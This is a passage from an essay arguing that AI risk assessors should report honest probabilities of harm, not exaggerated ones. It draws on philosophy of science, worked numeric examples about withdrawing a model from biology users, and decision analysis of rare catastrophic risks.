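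Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes. How sure someone should be that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus depends on whether it is for children or for animals, and the scientist who tests it may not know which. Similarly, an assessor whose report goes to many readers may not know what decisions they will use it for.

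Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This seems wrong for a person's own degree of belief, because someone can be 0.5% confident of something without first establishing how confident she is. Rudner's point has more force for a published estimate, because its author must decide when she has checked it enough to release it.

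The philosopher Heather Douglas later argued that values enter earlier still, when scientists classify their evidence. In one of her examples, pathologists studying dioxin, a toxic pollutant, examined slides of the same rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumors. A pathologist who counts every doubtful slide as a tumor will miss fewer tumors but raise more false alarms. Someone running a laboratory trial with an AI model faces the same choice when a novice's result is borderline.

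Douglas's argument shows that no estimate is entirely free of such choices, but it doesn't follow that assessors should add a bias on purpose. If the pathologist counts doubtful slides as tumors because missing a tumor is worse than a false alarm, and a regulator then sets a strict limit for the same reason, they have allowed for the asymmetry twice without noticing. They can avoid this if the pathologist reports the tumor count both with and without the doubtful slides.

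Rudner's own argument is about how much evidence to require. Like DeRose's bank example, it can justify asking for more evidence before calling a model safe, but it can't justify reporting a higher probability of harm.

### Readers who expect exaggeration

Readers who know that an agency multiplies the odds by 20 can undo the change and recover the original 0.5%, just as the owner of the clock that sets itself ten minutes fast can subtract the ten minutes. If the agency responds by multiplying the odds by 400, it has to report a probability of 67%.

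Readers who only suspect exaggeration are in a worse position. Suppose an official sees a report of 9.1% and thinks it equally likely that the agency was honest and that it multiplied the odds by 20. His estimate should be halfway between 9.1% and 0.5%, or about 4.8%. That is just below the threshold for withdrawing the model from biology users. If the agency was honest, the company should have withdrawn the model, and the official's suspicion has caused a miss.

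Some listeners put up with a dishonest alarm. Turner and colleagues mention pied babblers, birds that respond to drongos' alarm calls even though drongos sometimes give false ones to steal their food. The real warnings are valuable enough to make up for the lost meals. People with no better source may similarly keep listening to an agency that exaggerates, though they would still prefer one that didn't.

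Exaggeration also makes it harder to learn from new evidence. Suppose a new test gives a reassuring result that is five times as likely if there is no danger as if there is. An honest estimate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. Someone who starts from the published 9.1% arrives at 2% and still delays the release. Suppose instead that new evidence raises the honest estimate tenfold, to 5%, so that withdrawal becomes reasonable. A company that acted on the 9.1% has already withdrawn the model, so the new evidence does not change its decision.

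An agency that deliberately exaggerates a threat could keep an accurate estimate private, but everyone outside the agency would have to learn from the exaggerated estimate it published.

The agency's forecasting record would suffer too. Suppose it reports 9.1% for each of 100 unrelated dangers whose true probability is 0.5%. If its reports were accurate, about nine of the dangers should happen, but at the true probability there is a 61% chance that none will. Its readers would then have good grounds to ignore its next warning, whether or not that one was exaggerated.

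### Where explicit analysis falls short

Decision analysis cannot settle a disagreement about what matters. Righetti values a life at $8.75 million, a US government figure, and leaves economic and educational harm out of his main result. People also disagree about how to value research that never happens because a model refused to help. In the invented example, someone who thinks an attack would do $500 billion of harm instead of $100 billion would put the threshold for delay at 0.2%, and would delay the release at a credence of 0.5%. She can argue openly for her estimate of the harm. If she exaggerated the probability instead, she would hide the disagreement from everyone who had to decide.

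*Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) shows a similar dependence in its model of whether developers should release AI systems that anyone can download and modify. No policy was best in every case, and the best choice depended as much on the benefits people would get from the system, and on rare but very large losses, as on how quickly attackers could find a substitute.

An analysis can also leave out something important. Righetti's analysis excludes states, larger groups and other weapons. Adding those dangers would raise the total, for reasons that critics could examine. An assessor who suspects that she has missed others can add an allowance for them, provided she says how large it is. Omissions can also make a risk look too large. In their cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI does not help defenders, and they estimate about $68 billion a year in added harm. If AI helped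 defenders prevent three-quarters of the harm from the most common kinds of attack, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

Explicit decision analysis is hardest when the probability of harm is very small and the harm is enormous. Righetti found that historical data imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths for a serious epidemic. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the average fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from extremely rare events.

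This also affects his main result of 2,000 deaths a year, which is the median of his simulations. Expected loss depends on the mean, which a few terrible outcomes can pull far above the median. His 90% range is 146 to 35,000 deaths. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits that range fairly well, the mean is about four times the median. A cautious analyst can therefore defend an expected number of deaths well above 2,000 without exaggerating any probability.

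For extreme risks, the answer can depend on a probability that nobody can estimate. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people counts as 8,000 expected deaths, and a chance of one in 100,000 counts as 80,000. Righetti notes that it is difficult even to tell a one-in-100 chance from one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 without a long record of observations. An analyst can show the results with and without the extreme case. If a precaution is worth taking only when that case is included, decision-makers should know that, and they may do better to look first for precautions that are worth taking without it.
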